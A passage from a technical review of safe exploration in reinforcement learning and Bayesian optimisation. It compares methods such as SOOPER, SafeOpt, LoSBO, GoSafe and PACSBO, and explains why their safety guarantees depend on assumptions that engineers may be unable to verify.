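Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained the cautious policies on altered dynamics, such as a pole of a different length, then let each method continue learning on the true dynamics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy, and with CRPO and Primal-Dual, two standard methods for learning under a budget. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the budget. Wendl and colleagues checked each method against the budget using its highest average cost at any time in training, usually averaged over 128 runs, so the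 results don't show how many individual runs exceeded the budget.

SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled car to drive round three tyres to a goal. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for less than a crash. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy from the simulator and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout. It also stayed within the budget when the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

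In further tests, costs remained high on the two tasks tested when the simulated runs continued past the takeover point, because the new policy got no signal that it was triggering takeovers. When a hand-written braking rule replaced the learned cautious policy, the robot stayed within the budget but learned more slowly.

### Where practice departs from the proofs

The theorems require an uncertainty range that contains the true dynamics, which a suitable Gaussian process can provide. For larger problems, both methods use ensembles of neural networks, and the range estimated from the networks' disagreement is not guaranteed to contain the true dynamics.

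The weight on the penalty changes too. SOOPER's proof sets it at

λ = C · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √k) · β/σ

where C limits the cost per step and the size of the covariance function, k is the number of state variables and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With C = 1, γ = 0.99, k = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 would then add 5.9 to a step whose real cost is at most 1, and the cautious policy would hardly ever give up control. As and colleagues use a similar penalty in their image-based version and treat its weight as a setting to tune. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ on the cart and pole. Higher values kept the cost within the budget more reliably, and lower ones gave better performance.

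In the image-based tasks, As and colleagues also had no safe policy to start from, because a network with random weights cannot be used to identify safe actions. They let every method collect data for 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour and required safety only afterwards. This was less than 5 per cent of all the data, but still 200 full episodes. Their optimiser, which keeps the policy away from the safety limits, assumes unbiased estimates that they could not provide. It still mattered, because the system exceeded those limits during training when they replaced it with a more common optimiser and left the rest of ActSafe unchanged.

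Both methods also rely on resetting the robot to the start after each episode, so a robot that gets stuck loses only that episode. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single run without resets as an open problem, as well as limiting the probability of entering particular states. They describe related work by Prajapat and colleagues in which the agent replans a short distance ahead at every step so that it can always return to a safe state.

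### When safe exploration stops early

A system can follow all these rules and still leave much of the safe territory unexplored. The equilibrium paper studies this problem in environments without randomness, using an algorithm called safe equilibrium exploration. The algorithm's model lists the possible next states for every state and action. The algorithm finds the largest feasible zone under this model, observes the true result of every action in the zone, and uses these results to shorten the lists elsewhere. It assumes a Lipschitz constant, which here limits how much the next state can change between similar states and actions, so it can rule out any listed state that would break this limit.

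A shorter list makes it easier for a state and action to qualify, so the zone grows and yields more data. The process ends at an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the best that data from the zone can support. Safe actions outside the zone can then stay forbidden forever, as with the method of Bottero and colleagues, unless the designers add further assumptions. If the safe territory is in separate pieces, exploration will probably cover only the piece where it began.

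In the cart task, the dynamics have a true Lipschitz constant of 1.73. The algorithm began with an exact model of the dynamics near the resting point and a rough model elsewhere.

| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds before stopping | Share of the true safe zone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% |

The change between 1.90 and 2.00 is abrupt because each round depends on the one before. If the first observations rule out too few possibilities, the zone doesn't grow and there are no new observations to make. Reducing the starting knowledge had a similar effect. With the correct constant, halving the radius of the region where the dynamics were already known cut the final share from 100 per cent to 0.44 per cent.

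On a pendulum task, the algorithm stopped at 52 per cent of the true safe zone with the standard settings and at 10 per cent with a vaguer starting model. Some of this shortfall may come from the algorithm rather than from a real limit on what the system could safely learn. Removing every impossible next state is another NP-hard problem, so the algorithm uses a quicker test that misses some.

None of the runs broke a safety limit, including those that explored almost nothing. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* recommends starting with a Lipschitz constant that is too high and lowering it until exploration makes progress, without going below the true value. Designers who do not know the true value can estimate it from data, but the data come only from inside the zone, and the dynamics may change faster outside it. If they set the constant too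 low, the algorithm can rule out the true next state and classify an unsafe action as safe.

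## Why risk remains even when the estimates are sound

Even if the designers set the Lipschitz constant and every other constant correctly, the system can still do harm, because a sound danger estimate is a probability, and unlikely harm sometimes happens. Designers can lower the probability by giving up some exploration, but they can bring it to zero only by forbidding every action that their prior knowledge and the data do not prove safe.

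### What the guarantee promises

For both SafeOpt and the method of Bottero and colleagues, the guarantee for the whole run is

P(margin at xₙ ≥ 0 for every n ≥ 1) ≥ 1 − δ

Here xₙ is the nth action the system tries, and the run can be of any length.

The probability in this guarantee means something different from those in the robot arm's table. The table's 6.7 per cent for speed C expresses uncertainty about the arm. Of all the arms that might have produced the data, weighted by their probability, 6.7 per cent have a negative margin at C. In the guarantee, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, the true function is fixed and only the data are random. If the designers set δ to 1 per cent and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times on the same arm with fresh measurement noise, they should expect harm in at most about 10 runs. In a bad run, several readings at B might be too high by chance,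 so that C passes although its true margin is negative. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the guarantee would hold even if an adversary had chosen the true function, provided that the function met the premises.

Each premise excludes something that could happen to a real arm.

| Premise | What it rules out | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The safe seed is safe | Harm on the first trial | The slowest speed already overshoots by 4 centimetres |
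| The margin belongs to the class of functions that goes with the covariance function | Sudden jumps, if the covariance function is smooth | The gripper drops the part above a certain speed |
| The norm of the margin function is at most B | Changes too large or too steep for B | The margin falls from 1 to −1 between two very similar speeds |
| The noise averages zero, and large errors are as rare as R implies | Biased sensors and frequent wild readings | The sensor always reports half a centimetre too little overshoot |
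| The margin measures every kind of harm | Harm that nobody measures | The motor overheats while the arm stops in the right place |
| The true function stays the same | Wear and drift | The brake weakens during the run |

The norm measures how large and irregular a function is relative to the covariance function. If a function takes the values y at certain actions, and K holds the covariances among those values, its norm is at least √(yᵀK⁻¹y). Suppose that, before any data, the margins of two actions each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A function with a margin of 1 at both actions needs a norm of at least 1.03, but one with margins of 1 and −1 needs at least 4.47. Designers who set the bound B to 2 therefore assume that margins of 1 and −1 cannot occur at these two actions.

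The noise assumption is easier to check against a sensor's record. With R at 0.5, it allows errors larger than 2 centimetres in either direction at most about once in 1,500 measurements.

### Two arms that look the same

Suppose two robot arms behave identically at speeds A, B and C and differ only at D, where one has a margin of 1 and is safe, while the other has a margin of −1 and causes harm. Until the system tries D, any given series of measurements is as likely on one arm as on the other. A rule that chooses actions using only those measurements is therefore equally likely to try D on either arm. If it never causes harm on the harmful arm, it can never try D on the safe one.

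The argument covers rules that choose at random, and it doesn't depend on how the system measures information. A better danger estimate doesn't remove the risk, because if half of all such arms are harmful at D, 50 per cent is already the correct estimate.

Zero risk therefore requires the system to try only actions that are safe in every world its prior knowledge and data leave open. Data can rule out some of these worlds, but only if prior knowledge connects the actions the system has tried with those it has not. Fiedler and colleagues use this in an algorithm called LoSBO, which replaces the statistical danger test with two hard limits. One is the Lipschitz constant L, and the other is a largest possible measurement error E. After a measured margin y at some action, the algorithm admits any action at distance d for which

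y − E − L·d ≥ 0

Suppose the arm's margin changes by at most 1 centimetre per step of speed and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.5. A reading of 1.8 at B then means that the margin is at least 1.3 at B and at least 0.3 at C, so C is certainly safe. For D the bound is −0.7, so D stays forbidden for now. This guarantee has no δ, and the only remaining risk is that one or both of the limits are wrong. The designers have to know both limits before the run starts.

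*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways around the Heaven or Hell problem into three groups. Researchers can assume the learner can make up for any error, give it enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, or let it ask someone for help. A mentor who knows which kind of arm is on the bench can settle the question of D without a trial.

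Occasional help is not always enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied a learner that faces a new situation in every round and can ask a mentor what to do. They assumed that advice for one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk of disaster, and the learner cannot infer which action is safe in one section from advice about another.

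Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the learner asks for help 1,000 times. It has advice for at most a tenth of the sections and can only guess in the others, so it picks the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 0.0025 per cent, the learner has about 1 chance in 77,000 of avoiding disaster throughout, while the mentor would certainly avoid it. In general, as the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help falls towards zero, its worst-case probability of disaster approaches 1. The same paper gives an algorithm that avoids this result when the mentor's policy comes from a known and sufficiently simple class.

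### The price of a smaller failure probability

Most safe exploration methods accept a small δ instead of demanding certainty. Fiedler and colleagues give a confidence multiplier that a system can calculate from its own data:

β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det + 2 ln(1/δ))

In this formula, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes. The "ln det" term is the logarithm of a determinant calculated from the covariances among the actions tried so far. When λ is at most 1, this term equals twice the information, in nats, that the measurements have given. The ln det term replaces γ, the most information that any measurements could have given, in the multiplier used earlier.

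Let B, R/√λ and ln det all be 1. An action passes if its mean margin divided by its standard deviation is at least β. This ratio is 4.0 for speed A, 2.5 for speed B, 1.5 for speed C and 0.5 for speed D. With δ at 10 per cent, β is about 3.4 and only speed A passes. Speed A fails once δ is below 1.8 per cent, so at 1 per cent, where β is about 4.2, none of the four passes. Speed B narrowly fails even with δ at 50 per cent, where β is 2.54.

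If A is the safe seed, runs at A can still provide enough evidence to admit B. Suppose the margins at A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and the readings at A average 2.0, as expected, so the mean for B stays at 1.5.

| Failure probability δ | β at the start | Speeds that pass at the start | Runs at A before B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | A | 2 |
| 1% | 4.20 | none | 6 |
| 0.1% | 4.85 | none | 20 |
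| 0.01% | 5.41 | none | B never passes |

The multiplier β rises slowly as δ falls, but the number of runs needed rises much faster. Repeated runs at A can reduce the standard deviation for B only to 0.26, so B's ratio cannot exceed about 5.7. Each run also adds to ln det, which raises β. When δ is 0.01 per cent, β always exceeds B's ratio, so B is never allowed, even though its expected margin is 1.5 centimetres.

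As δ approaches zero, β grows without limit, so no finite multiplier gives zero risk. Under these assumptions about the noise, a system that required δ = 0 could never leave its safe seed.

### Safe regions that exploration never reaches

Accepting some risk does not make every safe action reachable. Bottero and colleagues' method and Berkenkamp and colleagues' version of SafeOpt are both guaranteed to succeed only within the region each can reach from the safe seed.

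*BOATS* (2024), which applies Bayesian optimisation to the control of thermoacoustics, demonstrates SafeOpt on a simple problem with an adjustable setting. The setting is safe between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15, and its best value is 14. SafeOpt starts in the lower range and finds the best setting there, but it never reaches the upper range. It could have found 14 if the designers had included a safe starting point nearby.

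The Lipschitz test makes such a crossing impossible. The test can certify 12.5 from a setting x in the lower region only if the margin at x is at least L times the distance from x to 12.5. But some settings in between are unsafe, with margins below zero. Since the margin can change by at most L per unit, the margin at x must be less than L times the distance to the nearest unsafe setting, which is closer to x than 12.5 is. The test therefore fails for every x in the lower region, however precisely the system measures. With a single adjustable setting and a correct L, the test prevents the system from entering the unsafe gap or reaching any setting beyond it.

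*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses SafeOpt to tune a communications network. The search continues until it can identify no new safe settings or no further improvement is possible. The network could still have better safe settings in another region at that point, even though the search may appear complete.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, found a way across such gaps for robots. They observed that SafeOpt treats each experiment as a single event, with no chance to intervene once it has chosen the settings. A robot usually takes some time to get into trouble, so a system can watch it and switch to a backup controller. GoSafe works in three stages:

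1. Explore settings with ordinary SafeOpt, always starting the robot from the same state.
2. Vary the starting state as well, to learn from which states each known controller can keep the robot safe.
3. Try settings from anywhere in the range, including ones that may be unsafe, and switch to a backup controller when the robot reaches the edge of the states known to be safe.

When the third stage finds a new safe region, the system returns to the first two stages to explore it. Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions about the robot's dynamics, this process finds the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They also tested it on a real pendulum.

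GoSafe avoids the problem of the two arms because a trial of bad settings need not end in harm. The system can start the trial, find out whether the settings are bad and stop in time if they are. To do this, it must be able to observe the robot's state continuously and have a backup that works quickly enough. It would not help with a drug dose that nobody can withdraw.

### Agents that must try everything

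A designer might respond by demanding that the system never give up on a possibly better action. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows where this leads: an agent that keeps trying everything ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. The exact condition on the agent, called strong asymptotic optimality, is that in every environment a computer could simulate,

V*(history) − V(history) → 0 with probability 1

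V is the agent's expected discounted future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, and V* is the highest V any policy could achieve from the same point.

Cohen and colleagues assume that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching 1, a condition they call the No Heaven Assumption. With probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which acting in a fixed, computable way for a limited number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

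The proof also compares two worlds. Suppose the agent has tried a dangerous manoeuvre ten times in the first world and never tries it again. The second world is identical so far, but an eleventh attempt there would bring maximal reward forever. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it sees the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way. It therefore misses that reward in the second world and is not asymptotically optimal there. An agent that is optimal in every computable world must make the eleventh attempt and, by the same reasoning, must keep trying forever. If each attempt has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is at most about 0.005 per cent, and its chance of surviving them all is zero.

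In the example of the two robot arms, a rule with zero risk must never try the untried action because it might be disastrous. But an optimal rule must eventually try such an action if it might lead to paradise, as in this proof. No rule can meet both demands unless prior knowledge rules out one of these possibilities.

The theorem also has a version for agents that are optimal only on average over time. For these agents, either the event happens or the opportunities for it stop taking up a steady share of their time.

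A useful agent need not be asymptotically optimal, so it does not follow that every capable agent will destroy itself. Asymptotic optimality is also a strange standard, because it compares the agent only with what is still achievable from its current position. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal. Plaut and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that an agent that chose Hell in the Heaven or Hell problem would count as successful.

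Cohen and colleagues accept that giving up on some possibilities can be reasonable. Their example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may at some point decide that more exploration is not worth the risk. They illustrate this with an agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50 per cent chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is higher than 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that it will never give one rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying, with a small chance of being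 wrong forever.

A system with a danger test also gives up on some actions for good, so the theorem does not show that it is doomed. Its designers then need another standard of success. Cohen and colleagues propose matching a mentor's performance, and they designed an agent called Mentee to do this. Mentee explores only by letting the mentor act, which it does more often when it expects to gain more information. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero.

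They tested Mentee in a small grid world with permanent traps, averaging over 20 runs. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor act in about 7 per cent of steps and earned more reward than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Despite the proof, Mentee can still destroy itself while acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

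## What happens when the danger estimates are wrong

Any danger test fails if its model generalises badly. Suppose the robot arm's model predicts the right mean margins, but its standard deviations are half as large as they should be. Speed B still passes the test, so the arm still runs at that speed, but the probability of harm is 10.6 per cent instead of the estimated 0.6 per cent.

| Speed | Estimated probability of harm | Probability with twice the standard deviation | Increase |
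|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.003% | 2.3% | about 700 times |
| B | 0.62% | 10.6% | 17 times |
| C | 6.7% | 22.7% | 3.4 times |
| D | 31% | 40% | 1.3 times |

Underestimating the standard deviations increases the probability of harm by the largest factor for the actions that looked safest, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly. The actual risk can therefore exceed the intended limit by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. For example, a confidence multiplier of 4.26 should keep the probability of harm to at most 0.001 per cent per trial. If the true standard deviations are twice the estimated ones, an action that only just passes has a 1.7 per cent probability of harm. A thousand independent trials of such actions would cause about 17 harms on average, compared with 0.01 if the estimates were correct.

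One wrong setting can cause an error of nearly this size. Suppose an untried action is one true length-scale away from an action that the system has measured exactly, but the designers have set the length-scale to twice its true value. The model then assumes a correlation of 0.88 between the two actions' margins, when the true figure is 0.61. It calculates that the measurement has reduced the standard deviation at the untried action to 47 per cent of its original value, when the correct figure is 80 per cent.

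More data may not reveal the mistake, because surprising results don't change the standard deviations unless the system also refits its settings. Many systems refit them as data arrive, but Fiedler and colleagues note that theoretical guarantees for this are only slowly emerging.

### Testing a multiplier of 2

People who use SafeOpt usually set the multiplier to a constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 in an early version of their drone work, and Baumann and colleagues used 3 in GoSafe. Fiedler and colleagues tested what a multiplier of 2 does when everything else about the model is right.

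In one experiment, researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10. For each function, they fitted a Gaussian process to each of 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, using the correct covariance function and length-scale. On average, the function was more than two standard deviations from the predicted mean at some point in 2,727 of the 10,000 fits.

The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, larger than the average. If 27 of the functions had failed every time and the other 73 never, the standard deviation would have been about 4,450, so a minority of functions probably caused most of the failures. The measurements also came from only a quarter of the range the team checked, so many of the failures may have been in places with no data nearby.

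A function can leave its bounds without causing harm, for example by rising above the upper bound. The team therefore ran SafeOpt itself to measure how often it tried unsafe inputs, using a multiplier of 2, a valid Lipschitz constant and 20 trials per run. Across 100 test functions, an average of 395 in 10,000 runs tried at least one unsafe input. On the worst function, 2,862 in 10,000 did.

They then replaced the constant with a multiplier calculated from the data and an assumed upper bound on the norm, setting the failure probability δ to 1 per cent. The table also includes LoSBO, their algorithm that tests safety with a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit. Performance ranges from 0 per cent at the safety limit to 100 per cent at the best possible value.

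| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier of 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
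| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the true norm, SafeOpt made no unsafe trial in a million runs, although the guarantee allowed up to 10,000 runs to fail. In exchange, nearly a third of the runs never got started. The multiplier is a sum that includes the norm bound, so a bound of 10 makes the multiplier at least 10, whatever the data.

With a norm bound of 2.5, SafeOpt's average failure rate was 0.86 per cent, below the permitted 1 per cent, but on the worst function it failed at 13 times the permitted rate. The guarantee should hold for every function separately, because an engineer with one machine faces the risk on that machine, whatever the average is.

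### Why designers don't know the norm

Fiedler and colleagues knew the true norm because they had built the functions themselves. One of their methods adds up copies of the covariance function centred on different inputs xᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient αᵢ. The norm then follows from

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Nobody has such a list of coefficients for a real robot arm.

Measurements can show only that the norm is at least a certain size, so they do not solve the problem. In the earlier example of two closely correlated actions, margins of 1 and −1 required a much larger norm than two margins of 1. After measuring a margin of 1 at the first action, the system would have to try the second to find out which case is true, and that trial might cause the harm that the norm bound is meant to prevent.

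The norm also covers the whole range of actions, including the dangerous ones, where behaviour often changes most abruptly. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its resting point is multiplied by a constant a at every step. If a is 0.9999, a distance of 1 shrinks to 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. A function whose result changes this much after a tiny change in one setting has a very large norm.

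For some common covariance functions, a function's norm can be written as a sum over its frequencies that weights high frequencies heavily, so functions that vary rapidly tend to have large norms. But Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that there is currently no reliable way to derive an upper bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge.

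Engineers could try different bounds on the norm until the failures stopped, but those are the failures they want to avoid. Setting a very high bound doesn't solve the problem either. In the tests, a bound only twice the true norm stopped two-thirds of the runs from starting, and engineers who don't know the norm can't tell whether their guess is double the true value or still below it.

### Imagined runs that drift towards familiar states

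World models can give misleading uncertainty estimates for a different reason. Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning system, learns from camera images. Its world model compresses the images so far into a list of numbers called a latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action. Dreamer then trains its policy on imagined runs, in which the model makes each prediction from the previous one without receiving new images.

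Many methods use ensemble disagreement to estimate how reliable such predictions are. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement rises as an imagined run departs from reality. They trained the model five times on each of four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three different bodies run or hop. They measured uncertainty by how much five additional networks differed in their predictions of each next latent state.

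For each trained model, the team selected the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. From each state they generated ten imagined runs of 50 steps, then ran the same actions in the simulator to see what would happen. To compare the two, they trained another network to estimate the body's position from the latent state.

The errors grew during the imagined runs from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not. It stayed low in runs from familiar states, while in runs from unfamiliar states it started high, as it should, then quickly fell to the same low level. When the model received a new image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar states and improved from unfamiliar ones.

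Berger and colleagues plotted the latent states of the imagined runs in two dimensions. Runs that began in unfamiliar states drifted towards regions where the model had plenty of training data. The team call these plots qualitative and present the drift as an observation, not a definitive finding. For comparison, they examined an ensemble that predicts the body's physical state directly, without images. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and the disagreement between its models was high, so the error was easy to detect.

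The drift would explain why disagreement falls while the error remains. Disagreement measures whether the networks make similar predictions from the current latent state, but not whether that state matches the real robot. If a running robot trips in a way that never occurred in training, the latent state might again describe a robot running normally after a few imagined steps. All five networks were trained on plenty of normal running, so they would make similar predictions from that state even though the real robot has fallen.

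The imagined runs also overestimated the reward. Berger and colleagues suggest this happened because the robot tended to be performing well in the familiar states. They did not measure forecasts of harm, but the same drift toward familiar states could make those forecasts too low if the familiar states are also the safe ones.

A method that penalizes disagreement for safety would then apply almost no penalty to the later steps of a run, where the errors are largest. Plan2Explore directs exploration toward disagreement in this kind of model, so it could also miss situations worth investigating. Berger and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how these models form their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix it.

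### How the search finds the test's mistakes

A few errors in a danger test can matter a lot when the system searches among the actions that pass. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate actions are dangerous, and the test passes 5 per cent of the dangerous actions and 95 per cent of the safe ones. On average, 0.5 dangerous actions and 940.5 safe ones pass. If the system chose at random from the actions that passed, it would choose a dangerous one about 0.05 per cent of the time.

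But the system looks for actions that would teach it something, and dangerous actions are often the unfamiliar ones. Suppose it is w times as likely to choose any given dangerous action as any given safe one. With the average numbers above, the probability of a dangerous choice is

0.5w / (0.5w + 940.5)

If w is 50, the probability of choosing a dangerous action is 2.6 per cent, about 49 times the probability with a random choice. Over 100 choices from fresh sets of candidates, the probability of at least one dangerous choice is about 93 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent if the choices are random. In the extreme case, every dangerous action is more novel than every safe one and the system always chooses the most novel action that passes the test. It then makes a dangerous choice whenever the test misses at least one of the ten dangerous actions, which happens 40 per cent of the time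 if the misses are independent.

The test is equally accurate in all these cases, so a developer who checked it on randomly chosen actions would measure the same 5 per cent miss rate each time. That check would not show how often the search chooses the dangerous actions that the test misses.

Searching through more candidates can also make it more likely that a harmful one passes the test. Suppose 100 settings are all harmful, each with a true margin of −1, and the lower bound that the test uses for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. A setting passes if its error is at least 1, which happens with probability 2.3 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 100 passes is 90 per cent.

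James Smith and Robert Winkler described a general form of this problem in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. If someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate will usually be too high, even if each estimate is right on average, because the option may have ranked first partly due to a favourable error. For example, if three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85. With 100 such options, it will average about 2.5.

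Combining a danger test with a search for novelty can steer exploration towards actions whose danger has been underestimated. The test removes actions that look dangerous, so any dangerous ones that remain are more dangerous than they look. The search may then favour them because they are unfamiliar.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge, which pulls extreme estimates towards more typical values. A Gaussian process does this automatically. If its assumptions are correct, the posterior remains right for whichever action the system picks, because the choice depends only on data that the posterior already takes into account. Otherwise, the posterior can be wrong for the chosen action, and the search may favour the actions for which the assumptions are most wrong.

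### A slope limit and a noise limit

One way to repair SafeOpt is to replace its norm bound with assumptions that engineers can check more easily. LoSBO assumes a Lipschitz constant L and a maximum measurement error E. It uses these two limits to decide which actions count as safe, and uses the Gaussian process only to choose among those actions.

A poor Gaussian process can slow LoSBO down but cannot make it unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues could therefore choose actions using a multiplier of 2, which had been unsafe in SafeOpt. LoSBO made no unsafe trials in a million runs, almost always got started, and had the best average performance. When they set the length-scale four times too long in another test, SafeOpt made unsafe trials even with a properly calculated multiplier. LoSBO's safety proof does not depend on the length-scale.

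The comparison gave LoSBO information that a real user would lack. Fiedler and colleagues set the Lipschitz constant, L, by measuring the steepest slope of each test function on a fine grid and adding 10 per cent. SafeOpt received the same constant, so the comparison was fair, but it shows only how well LoSBO works when L is right. For a real machine, the team suggests getting L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it from trials would require those trials to be safe already.

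Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, object that the Lipschitz constant and the noise limit are usually unknown too. But both have a plain physical meaning, which the norm lacks, so an engineer is more likely to notice an unrealistic value. A mistake is just as serious, however. In the earlier example, LoSBO admitted speed C after a reading of 1.8 at B, assuming that the margin changes by at most 1 centimetre per step. If the margin can actually change by 2 centimetres per step, it could be as low as −0.7 at C.

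The noise limit can also fail, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. If the designers set E to three standard deviations, about 1 reading in 740 will be too high by more than E, and the probability of at least one such reading in 1,000 is 74 per cent. Such a reading does not always admit a harmful action, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The noise in the tests had a maximum, and Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice that value. Without this extra allowance, an action with a true margin just above zero could give a reading below zero and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop.

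The team have not proved that LoSBO will explore successfully. SafeOpt's proof depends on also using the Gaussian process to determine what is safe, so it does not apply to LoSBO. They suspect that LoSBO could fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they saw no such failures in their experiments.

SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of possible settings, which becomes impractical with more than about three parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by directly searching the safe regions around past measurements. Each measured margin y guarantees safety within a distance of (y − E)/L. For the reading of 1.8 at B, with E at 0.5 and L at 1, the region extends 1.3 steps in each direction.

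### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the run instead of fixing it in advance. They start with the norm of the Gaussian process's mean function, which they can calculate exactly. As measurements fill the range, this norm tends to approach the true one from below, so using it directly would make the system too confident.

PACSBO corrects for this in two steps. First, a neural network estimates the true norm from the norm of the mean function and a measure of how densely the system has sampled. The network learns from runs on artificial functions with known norms. Second, the algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their average norm, and adds an allowance for the limited number of functions. With 5,000 functions whose norms span a range of 10, the allowance at 90 per cent confidence is 0.17. If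 the network's estimate is below the average plus the allowance, the algorithm generates more functions and, if that does not help, raises the estimate by a safety factor.

In one illustration, the true norm was 1. The required estimate was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method was therefore very cautious at first and less so as it gathered data.

PACSBO's new assumption is that its random functions have an average norm at least as large as the true function's norm. Tokmak and colleagues say this can fail when the true norm is very large, there are few measurements and the random functions are too smooth. The algorithm then has no guarantee, although it still adjusts its estimate to the data. They tested this case on a function with a norm of 2, deliberately making the random functions too smooth. SafeOpt, with a norm bound of 0.4, made an unsafe trial, while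 PACSBO made none.

PACSBO also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to balance a rod upright. There were no failures in 15 samples. Even if the samples had been independent and equally risky, this would rule out only failure rates above about 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

The 2024 paper gives a guarantee for the norm estimate but doesn't prove that the whole algorithm is safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues gave such a proof in 2025 for a revised method. The revised method sorts the norms of the random functions and takes a value near the top, whereas PACSBO averages them. With the settings in the experiments, the revised method generates 1,000 functions and can discard almost 80 of the largest norms. This gives a tighter bound than averaging.

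The revised method also calculates separate norms for small regions around the measured actions. The global norm may be large only because of abrupt changes in unsafe regions that the system will never enter. Local norms keep those regions from slowing exploration elsewhere.

The safety theorem has three adjustable levels. With confidence of at least 1 − κ in the norm estimates, every trial is safe with a probability of at least

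(1 − γ)(1 − δ)

where γ is the permitted probability of underestimating the norm. The experiments used κ = 1 per cent, γ = 10 per cent and δ = 1 per cent, so the guaranteed probability was 89.1 per cent. This is much weaker than the 99 per cent that SafeOpt offers with the same δ, but SafeOpt's figure assumes that the designers already know a valid norm bound.

The proof assumes that the true function's norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that produces the true function, so generating the random functions amounts to choosing a prior. In a test on 200 artificial functions, the method underestimated the norm in two cases, well within the permitted 10 per cent. But the team built these test functions in much the same way as the method builds its random ones, which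 makes the assumption more plausible than it would be for a real machine.

They then tested the method on six simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot called Ant. For each task, they trained a policy and then changed the environment, for example by adding wind. The method adjusted the policy by adding a constant correction to its actions, which improved performance on all six tasks with no safety violations. SafeOpt often broke the safety limits when its norm bound was low, and mostly explored too cautiously or stopped early when the bound was high. On a real Furuta pendulum, the revised method tuned two controller settings over 30 trials, all of them safe.

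### Allowing a fixed rate of harm

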